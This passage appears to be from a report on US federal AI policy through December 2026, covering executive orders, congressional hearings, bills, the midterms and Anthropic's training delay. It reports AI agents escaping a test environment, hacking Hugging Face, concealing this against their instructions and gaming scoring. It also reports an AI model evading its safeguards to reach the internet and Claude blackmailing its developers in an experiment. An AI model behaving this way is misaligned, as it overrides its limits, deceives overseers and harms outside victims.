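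A federal floor also gives companies little of what they wanted from pre-emption. The industry group CCIA, which had opposed SB 1047, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December 2026 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Fiefia, on the same panel, wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring back his own frontier bill because Congress has not acted.

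At the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state frontier laws. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a *Politico* report that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress meets.

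## Congress and the White House, 2023 to December 2026

The federal government had rules for frontier models before any state did. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no replacement. Over the same period, many more politicians in Washington began to say that AI might escape human control.

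### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, protection against theft and safety test results. The requirement was written for future models, since no known model had yet used that much computing power.

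The order described the models it covered partly by what they might do: help a beginner make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or make possible "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last of these is close to what Bostrom had called the treacherous turn. In 2016, White House staff had said that such concerns should have little impact on policy.

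Biden seems to have had personal reasons for concern. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Kingdon wrote that a policymaker's own experience can help put a problem on the agenda.

The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release, and any later president could revoke it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. In their platform that year, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order that made it national policy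 to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on the day of the inauguration. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost, which made the race look tighter than many people in Washington had assumed.

Trump's officials worried about a different danger, that China would build the most capable systems first. In their view, American safety rules would not protect anyone from those systems, and rules that slowed American companies would make a Chinese lead more likely. This risk is also speculative, since no country has yet lost an AI race, but it resembles arms races, which governments already know. Vance made the same case for speed in Paris that February.

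The administration kept some of the safety work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into how models work and how to control them. The Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, officials no longer required developers to report whether their models could help make a pathogen.

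### The members who brought it up

Concern about China also led many members of Congress to take an interest in AI risk. In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) describes the hearing as focused on beating China but with serious discussion of safety.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, said AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail its developers. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

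Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. This was a hard question for anyone who wanted to win the race, because talk of a race usually assumes that the winner will control what it builds, and finishing first would not protect a country from an AI that nobody could control.

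Transformer thought the mood was more durable than in the spring of 2023, but admitted this might be wishful thinking. That same week, Republicans were still trying to pass their ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

An analysis published online in January 2026 tried to cover all of Congress, not just the few interested members whose views come out in hearings. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score them. About 20 of the 535 members seemed to take human-level AI seriously. For 151, or 28%, the search found no substantial quotes about AI.

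These figures are rough. AI models did both the searching and the scoring, and the author called the scores noisy. A member who worries in private, or who spoke at a hearing the search missed, would look indifferent. But the author checked the quotes he published, and correcting small scoring errors would not raise the count from 20 members to 200.

The 20 or so members also disagreed about what to worry about. The analysis describes about a third of them as mainly or only concerned that China might develop human-level AI first. Taking human-level AI seriously had no obvious link to being on the left or right, though most of those with the greatest concern for human survival were Democrats. One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too high to ignore.

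On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members asking about federal workers who paste sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography, and a military model that might refuse an order to kill. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, admired a company's automated factories, which he called the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen, and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Several members were anxious about Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at getting past computer security.

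Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Reporters had laughed when Peter Doocy raised the subject at the White House in 2023, but nobody seems to have laughed this time. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

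Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had little faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. He imagined members ten years later finding that "the house is on fire". In May, 35 members of Congress signed a letter about the risks of advanced AI. That was more than the January analysis had found, but fewer than one in fifteen.

### What the agents did in July

That summer AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

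Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* puts the number of agents at over a thousand, but WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) puts it in the thousands. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios, the agents were looking for answers that would help them complete their assignment. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They also tried to hide what they were doing, and acknowledged in messages to one another that it went against their instructions.

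At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites. Senator Bernie Sanders, citing the Australian prime minister, later told the Senate that one had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. In September an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and onto the internet without permission. OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company had already paused some training for two weeks in August.

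People who feared loss of control could point out that the Hugging Face agents had done harm without malice. The agents attacked a company as a means of passing a test, as instrumental convergence predicts. A sceptic could answer that the agents escaped because somebody had built an insecure test environment, that OpenAI stopped them, and that nobody was hurt. Both accounts are accurate. The incident showed that capable systems will sometimes break out of their limits to reach a goal, but it did not show that people would be unable to stop a stronger system.

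Birkland's account suggests that an escape of this kind would soon fade from the agenda, but the Hugging Face attack had some advantages as a focusing event. A victim outside the laboratory reported it. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and anyone could read what they had written to each other. Politicians did not have to understand how a model works to see that hundreds of agents had cooperated on something their makers had not asked for.

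Congress still took about eight weeks to react. Members are usually away in August, and OpenAI, METR and another research group did not publish their reports until the 26th. On 3 September Sanders cited the attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But most members began to talk about AI and human survival only after an employee resigned.

### "I think he's wrong"

In July, more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The letter had much less effect in Washington than what Jacob Coxon wrote on 8 September.

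Coxon had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. He posted that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both Anthropic employees, publicly agreed with him. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

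It is not clear why one resignation had more effect than a thousand signatures. Coxon had given up money, which makes a warning easier to believe. He also posted just as members were returning from their summer break, less than two weeks after the reports on Hugging Face. A resignation is also a simple story about a person, unlike a letter about the pace of development.

Some Republicans responded too. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to ask about the Hugging Face attack. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which credits Reuters, says that Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar.

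In the House, Republican leaders showed no urgency. Solender reported that members had four more working days before the election, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027, if they won.

Not all Democrats were alarmed. One ranking member, the minority party's most senior member on a committee, told Solender anonymously that "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and added that a person who makes such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me".

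This is a fairly candid description of how Congress handles technical subjects. A ranking member with a small staff and a full calendar cannot judge Coxon's forecast without weeks of reading, and will reasonably rely on how accurate past forecasts were. But past false alarms don't show whether this forecast is wrong, and the lawmaker seems to have recognised that by asking for someone else to look into it.

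Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had asked at the June 2025 hearing about the risks of AI that automates AI research. He now wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", but he did not dismiss the warning. A law written in a panic could easily misjudge the danger. Moran had also sponsored a bill on the subject with a Democrat, which showed that he took it seriously.

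Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more dismissive. The Korea Daily, crediting Bloomberg, reported that he told a defence conference the warnings were little more than fear of data centres and of change, presented in well-written tweets. He warned against a recurring "doom loop" in which people predict mass unemployment or the end of humanity. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the real risks well enough.

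A company whose AI leaks its customers' secrets will lose customers, so competition does discourage some unsafe products. It gives less protection to outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test and could not have avoided it by buying from another company. Michael was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute might explain his tone, but it does not show that he was mistaken.

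Trump largely brushed off the concerns, WPLG reported, and said the United States must not fall behind China. His first AI order in 2025 and his support for data centres had the same purpose. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), he said communities that turned data centres away would end up "backwards and poor".

### The accord and the bills

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

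The accord was a real concession from a president who had rejected new limits earlier that month. It also went slightly further than the voluntary promises Biden had obtained from seven companies in July 2023, because it involved auditors. But Biden had followed those promises with a compulsory reporting rule within about three months. Trump had cancelled that rule, and his accord was voluntary.

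Members of Congress had several more demanding ideas. At the start of December 2026 they stood like this:

| Proposal | Who was behind it | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran | Require developers to build in an off switch that a person can use | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until there are federal safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September |
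| Bill on catastrophic risks | Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | Regulate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Reported as being drafted in September |
| Select committee on AI | Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Lieu | Give one group of members from both parties responsibility for AI | Proposed; the House Democratic leader had not decided in September |

The kill switch is the easiest of these to explain to voters, and a developer that cannot turn off its own system should probably not be running it. But somebody has to know when to press it, and OpenAI did not work out that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A switch would also not stop copies running on computers that the developer does not control, a problem that California's legislators had faced with open models.

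Sanders went much further, demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defined as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "independently beyond our control". Axios called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Hinton, Bannon and others had called for a ban in 2025, but not a permanent one.

He also answered the argument about China. His bill would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and if that worked, a ban would not give anyone the lead. It is much harder to say whether China would agree and how either country could check that the other was keeping its word. An American pause without an agreement would have the effect Trump feared.

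Axios noted that some people consider talk of doom another form of hype for the industry and would rather discuss how AI affects people now. Some critics on the left reject the premise. In Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger was the people who own the technology. Sanders agreed with her about the owners, whom he called oligarchs, but thought they might build superintelligence.

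A select committee would employ people to work on AI every day, as agencies do for nuclear safety and disease, so it could matter even if it sounds like a way to put off a decision. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work away from their own committees, but Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance.

None of these proposals had become law, and Congress had placed no safety duties on the companies trying to build human-level AI (AGI). It had passed AI laws on other subjects. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them. The defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

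### What voters did in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, they took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

Democrats will decide which bills get a vote and which company heads have to testify. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labour again, which would let him hold hearings. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over six Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each house, including 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans.

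On the same day, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Sanders later said that "46 out of 47 communities" had voted for a moratorium or limits. Other reports gave lower figures, mostly because people counted different things at different times.

Three days after the election, Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reported from full results that voters had favoured limits on data centre development in 40 of the 41 contests. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain large developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six contests held elsewhere earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 of 47. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) had reported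 at least 33 of 41 from an early count. FOX 2 Detroit cited a consultancy's figure of 44 restrictive measures, apparently counted differently.

Sanders had the number right, but Bonatesta had counted measures rather than communities, and four of those measures were about different pieces of land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 in November were not binding. Only five were complete bans. Twelve were partial bans, some of them only on large data centres, and three were six-month moratoriums. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that the most common approach was a limit on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts.

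The votes were mostly about living next to a data centre. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and strain on the local grid. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up their utility bills (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). A town's ban on buildings that use more than 25 megawatts may slow AI development slightly, but it does not show that its voters fear losing control of AI.

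AI played some part in the wider election. Mother Jones cites a national poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Because the poll combined the two, its result does not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) names the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country as the concerns that shaped the result.

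In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned in FOX 2 Detroit against concluding that this was why Husted lost. He thought data centres were part of a larger worry about what things cost.

The results may still influence what Congress does about advanced AI. Politicians saw that opposing AI companies could win votes, even in places Trump had carried. A senator who wants to pause AI because it might kill everyone can now find allies who want to pause it because of their constituents' power bills. They would agree on a moratorium on data centres, but perhaps little else.

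### Six weeks at Anthropic

Pressure for a slowdown also came from within the AI industry. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and in November it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI itself accounted for much of the increase.

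With his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said no particular incident or concern prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

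He also set out what he wanted from Congress:

- compulsory testing of models by the government or by organisations it licenses
- outside evaluators inside AI companies, with nearly the access that employees have
- a power to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures
- federal rules that states can go beyond in most areas

The third item is stricter than anything in California's SB 53. It resembles SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the regulator British MPs had asked for. Lotz reports that Amodei also promised that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. He meant this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

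Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He shared some of Trump's reasoning about China but drew a different conclusion. He believed the American lead was six to twelve months, which would leave some time to spend on safety, though not much.

A company already near the front has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down at once, so a general slowdown might benefit Anthropic. But Anthropic was slowing down alone, at least for the moment, which put it at a disadvantage. Investors were evidently not alarmed, since the price of Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose by almost 16% on the day the delay was announced.

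Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay the same day. They proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In 2023 Altman had told senators that a pause was the wrong approach.

Some people thought even January was late. Geoffrey Hinton, who briefed members of Congress that autumn, said they had "maybe a year" left to act. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, replied that action "can't wait until 2027". According to Common Dreams, she said Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. At the April roundtable she had asked about AI in the war with Iran and about how much energy AI uses.

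### Sanders on the Senate floor

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino pointed out that only a president can formally declare one. No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill had not moved since September. It will expire with the current Congress in January, when he plans to reintroduce it.

Sanders relied heavily on statements by experts and company heads, and he did not always report them carefully. In the text that NDTV Profit reproduces, he said that Anthropic was delaying its model for fear that it would escape human control. Amodei had said that no specific concern prompted the delay. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) went further and called the delay a halt. Sanders also claimed that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". The researchers in the newest AI Impacts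 survey gave this even odds by 2042, though they answered in 2024 and some probably expect it sooner now.

Sanders reminded senators of recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and of a multi-day outage in a classified National Security Agency system. He then turned to Burnham's remarks about AI-assisted cyberattacks. He did not say that AI had caused the outages, and he offered no evidence about their cause, but a listener could easily have concluded that AI was responsible.

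Sanders compared AI to a toy that has injured children and to a restaurant that has made its customers sick. Officials would act at once in both cases, but only after the harm, and he was asking Congress to act before it. A new drug would have been a better comparison, because its maker has to show that it is safe before selling it.

He was more careful with people who disagreed. He said they would call him an alarmist and tell him that what he feared would never happen. He conceded that "maybe they're right", but said he would still "rather be safe than sorry".

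For much of the previous year Sanders had talked about AI mainly as a threat to workers. In October 2025 his office released a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and in June 2026 he proposed paying every American $1,000 a year from a public stake in AI companies. He began his speech with the possible loss of many millions of jobs, then turned to privacy, children addicted to screens, and the stability of American democracy. He told the Senate that all these issues were enormously important, but that the future of the human race was "a concern that is even greater". Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, had read out a sentence about the end of humanity in May 2023 and taken it to be about employment.
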